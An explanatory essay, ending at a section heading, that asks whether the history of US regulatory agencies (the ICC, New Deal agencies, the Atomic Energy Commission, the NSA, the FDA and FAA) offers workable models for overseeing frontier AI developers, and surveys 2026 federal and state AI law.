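# Do the Precedents of the Administrative State Transfer to Oversight of Frontier AI?

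## The administrative state, frontier AI and what it means for a precedent to transfer

The administrative state is the set of agencies to which a legislature delegates power to make rules, issue licenses, inspect and punish. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. American agencies have regulated railroads, stock exchanges and nuclear plants for generations. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, and people who disagree about whether to create one often argue from the history of the older agencies. Some see that history as proof that a democracy can build a strong regulator and keep it under control, while others see it as a warning. Both sides need to test their assumption that experience with freight rates and reactors carries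 over to AI models.

### Agencies, delegation and checks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a fairly typical agency, crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. Congress left most of the content of those standards to the agency's engineers. The statute requires little more than that each standard be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. A legislature's grant of power to an agency, often in broad terms, is called delegation. US agencies usually use this power through rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with the force of law.

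Legislatures delegate because they lack the time and expertise to decide questions such as how strong a car roof must be, and because the right answers change. The drawback is that unelected officials make binding law. Many agencies also investigate breaches of their own rules and hold the first hearing on them, so one body does work that constitutions usually divide among three branches.

Agencies therefore need checks. A check here means any person or institution outside an agency that can learn what the agency does and stop, reverse or punish it. Few institutions are equally good at learning and stopping. Courts are strong at stopping. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a person injured by a rule can ask a federal court to review it, and the court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. But courts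 can't act until someone sues, and they need a record. Congress can amend the statute, cut the agency's budget or summon its head to a hearing, if enough members care. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can open files that outsiders never see, but they can mostly only recommend changes. State governments can sue federal agencies, pass their own laws and decline to lend their staff to federal programs. Reporters and organized citizens have no formal power to reverse anything, but they supply the knowledge and pressure that the other checks usually need before they act.

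### The narrow corridor

The best-known general theory of how such checks keep up with government is in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The book begins with the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, a king who built a splendid city and abused everyone in it. The gods answered the people's complaints by creating a double, Enkidu, strong enough to block him, but the two fought, became friends and conspired together. Acemoglu and Robinson take the story as a parable about checks and balances that come from above. They argue that a constitutional guarantee is worth little without a vigilant public.

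Their model has two variables, the power of the state and the power of society. It borrows the term Leviathan from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state strong enough to end private violence. When the state is much more powerful than society, it is a despotic Leviathan, and their main example is imperial and modern China. When the state is too weak, the Leviathan is absent, and people live either with constant violence or under a "cage of norms", customs so strict that they keep the peace by suppressing individual choice. In the narrow corridor between the two, a capable state and a mobilized society balance each other, and the state is a shackled Leviathan.

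Staying in the corridor takes continuous effort. The state acquires new capacities as new problems call for collective action, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only while society's ability to control the state grows at the same rate. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay where she is. In an interview for MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu credited democracy and liberty to people who organize and set limits themselves, not to "clever institutional design".

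The theory predicts that each new regulator makes the state more powerful, and that this is safe only if courts, legislators and citizens gain a matching ability to watch it. The lag is the time between the creation of a state power and an effective check on it. The theory also treats the lack of a regulator as a danger, because a state too weak to restrain private power also fails its citizens.

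A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the model never specifies where the parallel growth of state and society must stop. The reviewer argues that every increase in state power brings mandates and bans that fall on individuals, and so on society. An endless race would therefore lead to an absurd result, a state with total power over a society that has total power to resist it. This argument treats power as a fixed stock, so that whatever the state gains society must lose, but many state capacities do not work that way. When a government crash-tests cars and publishes the results, for example, buyers are better able to look after themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson also acknowledge that the race can turn zero-sum. Still, the reviewer is right that the model lacks a stopping point. It recommends balance without providing a way to measure it, so a legislator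 in 2026 cannot use it to judge whether a proposed agency is one step too many.

The reviewer is also uneasy about treating "society" as a single actor, and AI makes this problem worse. The book defines society as everything outside the state and its elites. A frontier developer worth a trillion dollars is therefore part of society, and if it fended off a regulator, that would count as a gain for the people. The theory is a good guide to what to look for, but judging whether a given check works requires looking at particular people and what they are able to do.

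### Who oversees frontier AI in the United States

As of December 2026, the federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no general power to forbid a release. Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework as of September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

The testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. On September 29 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation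 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, help industry write voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The page mentions no power to inspect, fine or prohibit. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the center test models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

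The center is small and unsettled. An Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News in November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of the center's public work continues. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that a model gives its user.

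Security agencies hold the other federal role. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name it among the bodies the NSA director consults on the determination. The section may not be read to authorize mandatory licensing. The order also states, as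 is standard in executive orders, that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The White House finalized the voluntary framework on August 3 without disclosing the document or its metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026), and had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, objects in *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (Blaze Media, 2026) that the order moves judgment from NIST, which works openly, to security agencies with secret criteria. The objection is partly fair, because a secret threshold is hard for a court or a reporter to examine. But the government cannot use the threshold to block anyone's product, so the secrecy matters less now than it would if Congress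 made the process compulsory. Since the summer, Trump has added a voluntary safety pact with the leading companies and a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, which will coordinate federal work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026).

Binding law comes from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). New York and Illinois have followed the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They did so despite federal opposition. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were legislating at an increasing rate six months after the president warned them not to.

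Illinois went furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year and may have no financial interest in that auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The penalties it lists, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for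 a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

The state laws constrain firms but not the NSA or CAISSI. Illinois also exempts incident reports and unredacted audits from its freedom-of-information law, which keeps them from the press. No powerful federal AI regulator exists yet, so whether old checks would work on one is a hypothetical question.

### When a precedent transfers

Agencies of the past stayed within bounds because particular people could check them. For example, a shipper could sue over a rate, and a committee could read the files. A precedent transfers to frontier AI only if the conditions that made the old check work still hold. The five most important conditions are time to react, knowledge independent of the regulated firm, jurisdiction over that firm, the state's need for many human officials, and overseers who cannot simply be dismissed.

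Time matters because most checks operate after the fact. That is tolerable when the harm builds slowly or can be undone. A court can order a railroad to refund an overcharge years later, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports on an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic contrasts AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly". Such legislation would bind Amodei's company, and Axios expects critics to accuse it of seeking rules that lock in its lead. Still, the Illinois timetable supports his claim that legislation is slow. The governor signed the act in July 2026, and the audit duty starts about eighteen months later.

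A crash laboratory gives a safety agency independent knowledge, because the agency can wreck a car without consulting the manufacturer. CAISI sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Even the Illinois auditor, whose pay must not depend on the result, works under security rules that the developer may impose, including limits on taking notes. A regulator in that position can be honest and diligent and still know only what the firm lets it see. Any court or legislature that relies on the regulator's findings is limited in the same way.

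A government can learn what a model does without having jurisdiction over the company that made it. CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and could do so without the company's help because anyone can download the model's weights. But it could not have ordered Z.ai to change the model, and neither could any American court whose judgment Z.ai was free to ignore.

The need for human officials is the least obvious condition, since it limits the state itself. Agencies have always acted through inspectors, clerks and lawyers. A legislature has to fund their salaries, which limits how much an agency can do, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter. The public learned of CAISSI's new reporting line because two former officials described it. If software takes over inspections and casework, a government could enforce far more law while relying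 on fewer people who might object.

Finally, someone who oversees a powerful firm or office must be able to deliver bad news without losing the job. CAISSI's director lost the post in April 2026, within days of being hired. Congress has often tried to give agency heads job security through for-cause protection, a legal bar on dismissing them except for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ruled on this protection in 2026.

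These conditions matter more for some checks than for others. A lawsuit depends on time and jurisdiction but hardly at all on the size of the agency's staff, while a leak requires staff who could leak. A precedent may therefore transfer in part. It may also transfer when a condition has been lost, because law can sometimes restore that condition. For example, a statute that compelled developers to open their models to government testers would partly substitute for the crash laboratory.

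The choice of cases can also mislead. If checks caught up with state power in four expansions out of ten, a historian who studied only those four would find a perfect record and learn nothing about why the other six went differently. The Cato Institute review lists Weimar Germany and Chávez's Venezuela among the places where, by Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, society lost what the state gained. It adds that classical Athens and the Italian communes fell to despots within a few centuries despite elaborate safeguards against them. American agencies all come from a country that stayed, on the whole, inside the corridor. Their history can show how a check worked and what it depended on, but not how likely the next one is to arrive.

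The bias also operates within a single case. The record includes only the abuses that a court, a newspaper or someone else discovered, so the checks look more reliable than they were. An agency that was eventually brought under control may also have done years of damage first, and the length of that delay mattered more to the people it harmed than the final outcome.

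## How checks followed state power in four American expansions

In four large expansions of American government, an effective check came anywhere from before the new power to 26 years after it. Courts were restraining the railroad commission before it had clear authority to set rates. Congress created the nuclear program and its overseer in the same statute. The New Deal agencies operated for 13 years before Congress set rules for how they all had to act, and the National Security Agency (NSA) operated for 23 before anyone outside the executive branch examined its work closely. The two quickest checks both went wrong, because the courts crippled the railroad commission and the nuclear program's overseers became champions of the agency they oversaw.

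### Railroads

Between 1850 and 1890 American railroad track grew from 9,000 miles to 166,000, and the law did not keep up. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes an 1871 crash at Revere, near Boston, in which a speeding train hit a stationary one and killed 29 passengers. Investigators found that the railroad had broken no law. Farmers and small shippers complained that railroads charged captive local customers more than long-distance shippers. State commissions tried to help them, but in *Wabash* (1886) the Supreme Court barred the states from regulating interstate rates.

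Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act* the following year. It required "reasonable and just" rates and created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which could compel testimony, inspect a railroad's books and impose uniform accounts. The ICC could not enforce its own orders, so when a railroad ignored one, the commission had to sue, and the judge could hear new evidence and decide the whole dispute afresh. *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* (Merrill, 2011) reports that the average case took four years to reach a final judgment.

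One of those cases ended the commission's first attempt to set rates. In May 1894, after complaints from freight bureaus in Cincinnati and Chicago, the ICC found the rates to several southern cities unreasonable and set ceilings on them. Shipping first-class goods from Cincinnati to Atlanta, for example, was to cost no more than 86 cents per hundred pounds. The railroads did not comply, and the commission went to court. Its lawyers argued that if it could only tell a railroad to be reasonable, without naming a figure, its order would amount to "a moral lecture". In May 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the commission in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, holding that Congress had never given it the power to prescribe rates. The commission also could not set rates indirectly, by finding what had been reasonable in the past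 and asking a judge to order it for the future.

The railroads won fifteen of sixteen Supreme Court cases on the ICC's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in a dissent later in 1897 that his colleagues had stripped the ICC "of authority to do anything of an effective character".

As a way to stop an agency, this check worked very well. The railroads knew exactly what the commission had decided about them, could afford good lawyers and faced judges willing to decide the cases afresh. But the agency had little power to abuse, and stopping it hurt shippers. For 19 years they had a legal right to reasonable rates but no regulator with clear authority to set them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the Leviathan was closer to absent than to despotic. The ICC shared the blame with the judges, since it had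 sided with the railroads in most cases during its first few years.

Theodore Roosevelt campaigned on regulatory reform in 1904, and in 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which expressly gave the ICC power to set maximum rates. The ICC's orders would now take effect after 30 days unless a court suspended them, and a railroad that disobeyed faced a penalty of $5,000 for each offense, so the railroad, rather than the ICC, had to go to court.

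Senators realized that this would change little if judges went on retrying every case, and they argued about judicial review for nearly four months. One camp wanted courts to hear only constitutional claims, chiefly that a rate was low enough to confiscate the railroad's property. The other wanted judges to be able to block any rate they considered unreasonably low. Merrill argues persuasively that the standard of review decided how far the reform would go, although the historian Gabriel Kolko later dismissed the debate as a sideshow. Every clarifying amendment failed, and the act passed without a standard. Merrill reads the omission as a message from Congress to the Supreme Court that the public was angry about its treatment of the ICC, and that Congress would do something more drastic if the justices did not back off.

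The Supreme Court quickly defined how judges would review the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1907 it ruled that shippers had to take complaints about unreasonable rates to the commission before any judge could hear them. In 1910 it said it would review whether an order was constitutional, whether it fell within the power Congress had delegated, and whether the commission had used that power so unreasonably as to exceed it. It would not overturn an order merely because the judges thought it unwise. In 1912 the Court said it would accept the commission's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supported them, a test that appeals courts already used for jury verdicts. In 1913 it required the ICC to hold hearings and base its decisions on a written record that a court could inspect.

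American judges still review agencies in roughly this way. The arrangement lasted because it gave each side a job it could do. The commission found the facts, and the courts kept it within the law and made it show its evidence. This division of work took shape four to seven years after Congress granted the power to set rates, although Merrill notes that the justices sometimes returned to their earlier practice.

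### The New Deal

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Congress and President Franklin Roosevelt created more than 20 agencies in 1933 and 1934, with responsibilities ranging from crop prices to banking. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 went furthest by letting the President give the force of law to "codes of fair competition", which trade associations largely wrote for their own industries.

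The Supreme Court struck down parts of that act in two cases in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, which concerned oil quotas, the government admitted that it had been enforcing a clause of the petroleum code that officials had deleted by mistake. Neither the oil producers nor the prosecutors had known, because no one published such orders in a regular place. Congress responded that summer by creating the *Federal Register*, the daily gazette in which agencies still publish their rules. In *Schechter Poultry*, the Court held unanimously that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power with too little guidance, and the industrial codes collapsed. The Court ruled against the government twice more in 1936, over coal and farm programs.

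This check arrived within two years and lasted about two more. It was blunt because the justices told Congress it could not have the agencies in that form, rather than supervising them. Roosevelt won re-election in a landslide and in early 1937 asked Congress for power to appoint up to six more justices. Congress refused. By then the Court had begun to uphold economic regulation, and by 1944 it was approving wartime price controls under delegations that, in Caputo's judgment, it would have rejected a decade earlier.

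The more durable check took a longer political fight, which *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026) recounts. Republicans and Southern Democrats wanted strict procedures and strong judicial review because they expected conservative judges to obstruct liberal agencies. Their Walter-Logan bill, which Congress passed in 1940, would have required hearings before most rules and opened those rules to immediate challenge in court. Roosevelt vetoed it that December, and the House failed to override him.

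Liberals had also begun to have doubts. Roosevelt's attorney general had appointed a committee of eight New Dealers and four conservatives, which proposed a milder approach. Its majority thought courts should stop agencies from exceeding their authority and "check extremes of arbitrariness or incompetence", without trying to ensure each decision was correct. The Second World War then gave both liberals and conservatives reasons to dislike agencies. The Office of Price Administration rationed more than nine-tenths of consumer goods and issued a 40,000-word order on how to butcher beef. The War Production Board steered contracts to a few favored corporations.

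Roosevelt had also appointed many judges, so liberals feared judicial review less. Conservatives realized that those same judges might obstruct a Republican administration, so they became willing to accept weaker judicial review. In 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act passed both chambers by voice vote, with no recorded dissent.

The act divides agency action into rulemaking, which sets general standards, and adjudication, which covers nearly everything else and mostly concerns particular parties. It lets injured parties sue. It also makes notice and comment the standard procedure for ordinary rules and requires each final rule to include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Interpretive rules and policy statements, which lawyers now call guidance, need no comment period. Formal hearings use trial-like procedures, and the officials who investigate and prosecute a case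 may not also decide it. Mechanick points out that most of this codified what courts and the better agencies were already doing. The comment procedure was new, and was a response to the complaint that agencies consulted only the industry groups they already knew.

The 13-year lag from 1933 overstates how free the agencies were. Courts reviewed the orders of several agencies both before and during the New Deal, following the model used for railroads. But there was no common set of rules, because neither party would accept one while it expected to control both the agencies and the courts. The act passed when both parties could imagine an agency ruling against them.

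### Nuclear energy

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the War Department drafted a bill to put atomic energy under a powerful commission close to the military. President Truman backed the bill, then privately withdrew his support, partly because the bill made the commissioners hard to remove. Scientists who had worked on the bomb became political activists in the debate, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and put government in control of fissionable material, so the AEC owned much of what it oversaw.

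The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a secret program that few legislators could understand. The same statute created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the AEC, and required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". On paper, there was no lag between the grant of power and the check on it. The committee's own history (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974) dates its organization to August 2, 1946, the day after Truman signed the act, although it did not become fully operative until 1947.

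The committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, as Davis (2004) explains in *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could report legislation, and when the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, its members negotiated the compromise. From 1951, certain AEC decisions could not take effect until they had been before the committee for a set period, which gave it a chance to block them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to inform the committee to cover the Defense Department's nuclear work.

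These rights kept the committee's members informed. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The committee could also punish secrecy. When the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s, saying he was the President's confidential adviser, committee members fought him until he declined a second term. They confirmed his successor only after he assured them that he shared their view of how the AEC should be run.

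But the committee wanted more nuclear power. Its members shared what Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, called a "positive sense of mission", and they pushed a cautious AEC to go faster. Time's *Dangerous Deadlock* described them in 1953 as an "effective board of directors" for the atomic program. The comparison fits because directors generally want their company to grow. In its own account, the committee described its "watchdog" role as ensuring adequate progress and sensible spending, and did not mention safety there. It proudly listed the programs it had "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and the breeder reactor.

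The arrangement became more dangerous after 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. As the NRC's *History* explains, the new law required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The oversight committee had the same conflict, which an outside committee might have caught. Other legislators could not easily step in, because the committee kept restricted information from them and most had little interest in the subject.

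The pressure to change came from people who were not bound by the secrecy. In 1971 opponents of a reactor at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay, persuaded a federal appeals court that the AEC was not taking environmental harm seriously enough when it licensed plants. Safety groups attacked the agency's double role, and some members of the joint committee began to share their concern. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law dividing the AEC into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished it the next year.

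Safety therefore had no regulator of its own until 20 years after commercial licensing began. The joint committee had the access, expertise and legal powers that most overseers lack, but none of its members had a reason to say no, and no rival committee could see the same files.

### Intelligence

Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a secret memorandum. The agency intercepted foreign communications, and for years the government did not acknowledge its existence. Congress had passed no statute defining the agency's powers, so courts had no such law to enforce, and people whose messages it read could not find out.

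In December 1974 Seymour Hersh revealed in *The New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency had been spying on Americans. Five weeks later the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate. The Church Committee had subpoena power and a large staff, and it obtained internal files from agencies that had never opened them to outsiders. It found that three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945, in a program called SHAMROCK. By the early 1970s analysts at the National Security Agency were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. The agency also kept a watch list that included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. Church made SHAMROCK public in November 1975 over the Ford administration's objections.

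Two permanent checks followed. The Senate created a standing intelligence committee in 1976 and the House did so in 1977, both borrowing the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the atomic energy law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court of federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. Government lawyers who want to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes must show these judges that the target is probably an agent of a foreign power. The court meets in secret and originally heard only from the government.

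For ordinary wiretaps, this design resembles the way police get a search warrant, also without the suspect present. It worked much less well when the government brought the court a new legal theory. In 2006 the judges began approving orders that required telephone companies to hand over records of essentially all their customers' calls. The statute covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that every record was relevant because investigators might need to search the whole set, and no opposing lawyer was present to dispute that reading.

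The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a copy of one of the orders. Documents that the government then declassified showed that the court had enforced limits on the program. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA was checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard, and he restricted the program for months. But the court had no investigators of its own, so it depended on the government to report violations candidly, and the government reported these more than two years after they began.

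The intelligence committees had known about the program, but their knowledge did little good. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so in public. Davis had noted nine years earlier that these committees had the same right to information as the joint committee, in identical words, and that the 9/11 Commission still called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional.

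Once the facts were public, existing checks worked fairly quickly. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. After the disclosures that June, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that its own phone company had received one of the orders. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorized bulk collection. A month later Congress ended the practice, allowed the surveillance court to hear from independent lawyers and required the government to release the court's important opinions, at least in edited form.

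The table below shows how long each check took to arrive after a power was granted. Each case has more than one row because that length of time depends on the starting point chosen.

| Power | Check | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ICC's power to set rates, 1906 | Supreme Court ruling against rate-setting, 1897 | Nine years before the power |
| ICC's power to set rates, 1906 | Judicial review on the commission's record, 1910–1913 | 4 to 7 years |
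| New Deal agencies, 1933 | Supreme Court defeats, 1935 (largely reversed from 1937) | 2 years |
| New Deal agencies, 1933 | Administrative Procedure Act, 1946 | 13 years |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 | None |
| Licensing of commercial reactors, 1954 | Law creating a separate safety regulator, 1974 | 20 years |
| National Security Agency, 1952 | Church Committee, 1975–1976 | 23 years |
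| National Security Agency, 1952 | Surveillance court, 1978 | 26 years |
| Court-approved bulk phone records, 2006 | Public disclosure, 2013, and repeal, 2015 | 7 to 9 years |

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, explains much of this history by a "capability-accountability trap". A new technology creates problems that existing institutions cannot handle, so the government hires experts and gives them power. Judges, legislators and voters cannot control the experts' work because it is too technical for them to understand. Capability here means the government's ability to process information and act at the scale of the problem. Accountability covers democratic control and the rule of law. The link between them is "scrutability", or how easily an outsider can understand what an agency did, why, and who was responsible.

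Caputo argues that American law has only partly escaped the trap, and always with the same tools. It divides authority between agencies and their overseers, makes agencies explain their decisions on a record, and forces them to disclose information. These tools spare judges from redoing the expert's work. A court in 1913 could check that the ICC had held a hearing and gathered evidence without knowing the proper freight rate to Atlanta. After 1946, courts could review a great many agencies this way, and judges largely asked whether an agency had reached its decision properly rather than whether the decision was right.

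The pattern recurred in the 1970s and 1980s, when Congress told agencies to regulate pollution, workplace chemicals and other hazards that only scientists could measure. Courts began to take what lawyers call a "hard look" at whether an agency had considered the relevant factors and answered the main objections. They usually deferred to the agency on the science itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, because judges were in no position to predict the technology. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during the deliberations in *Chevron*, the 1984 case that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

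Procedure can slow agencies down, and Caputo's best example is a recent air-quality rule. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, the limit for fine particles. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it defended the result in a 200-page preamble, although the 1946 act requires only a "concise general statement". Agencies write at such length because they expect to be sued. They give most attention to comments from companies that can afford to sue, so a procedure meant to open government to everyone favors those with good lawyers. Caputo argues that each requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but that together the requirements made government slower and harder to understand.

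One rule is not enough to establish how much delay is typical, and three years may be a reasonable time to spend on a standard that affects the whole country. Mechanick argues that the 1946 act was broadly successful, and that the burden came from stricter requirements that reformers added from the 1960s onward, after they lost faith in government over pesticides, highways and Vietnam. If Mechanick is right, a legislature can require notice, comment and judicial review without causing most of the delay.

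### Complexity or politics

Many historians emphasize politics over technology. Elizabeth Sanders, in *Roots of Reform* (1999), traces the ICC to decades of organizing by farmers. Stephen Skowronek, in *Building a New American State* (1982), argues that the Supreme Court retreated after 1906 because it saw its own position becoming precarious. Caputo concedes much of this in a footnote, acknowledging that the ICC did not arise "mechanically from railroad complexity" and that coalition politics shaped the New Deal agencies. The article emphasizes technology because other scholars have studied it less.

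The railroad case is a good test of the two accounts because the Court changed its behavior so suddenly. In the 1890s, judges heard new evidence and confidently set aside the ICC's findings. If they later deferred because they could not understand freight rates, they should have deferred then too, since railroad economics did not become much harder between 1897 and 1910. By 1910, however, voters had elected a reforming president and Congress had spent months debating how far to restrain the courts, so politics explains the timing much better. Caputo's account better explains the form of the settlement, since a Court that wanted to retreat still needed a role it could perform, and reviewing a record was one.

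The nuclear case fits the trap even less well. The joint committee understood the atomic program better than almost anyone outside it, and that understanding made its members more enthusiastic about the program. As Caputo says, scrutability is only a precondition for accountability. In this case, accountability also required opponents to organize, sue and lobby until Congress listened.

Mobilization has its own weaknesses as an explanation, because the groups that organize are not always the public. Railroads and their lawyers brought about the defeats of 1897, and opponents of the New Deal's labor and welfare policies did much to start the campaign for administrative procedure. Such pressure may produce a check that serves those who pushed for it and harms others, as it harmed the shippers.

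People also could not mobilize against SHAMROCK, which ran for 30 years, because they did not know about it. Any voter could have understood, without technical knowledge, that the government was reading private telegrams. The Senate began its investigation five weeks after a newspaper article about a different agency, which suggests that most of the 23-year lag was spent waiting for a disclosure.

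## The case for an AI regulator built on earlier agencies

People who want a federal AI regulator accept that some agencies did harm and that others let industry do it. But they argue that earlier technologies also seemed too new and technical for officials to follow, and that expert agencies with limited powers still did useful work. They see the early ICC's weakness and the AEC's double role as design errors that Congress later corrected. An AI agency, they argue, could start with those corrections: clear statutory powers, public rulemaking, judicial review on a written record, and no duty to promote the industry it regulates.

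*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument most confidently. It criticizes doubters for having "lost faith that we can do hard things", and it takes most of its plan from older programs. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Under the plan, NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish a similar scale for AI within six months, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Federal examiners already work inside large banks and nuclear plants, and the plan would also place examiners inside AI companies.

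### Medicines and aircraft

Advocates of an AI regulator most often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, begins with a disaster that made the FDA powerful. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. No one tested it for toxicity until patients began to die. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people before inspectors recovered what was left.

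Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug and could not test whether it worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. An AI regulator could likewise start with limited powers and gain more as officials learned the work. However, the FDA gained each of these powers only after a disaster, and proponents of an AI agency hope to create it before one happens.

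*Certified Safe* credits the FAA's certification of aircraft designs with helping to hold deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024, at more than ten million flights a year. That count ends before January 2025, when a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people. It also leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Approval doesn't guarantee safety, but the FAA could also withdraw an aircraft it had wrongly approved. After the second MAX crash, it grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months.

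### Three proposals for an agency

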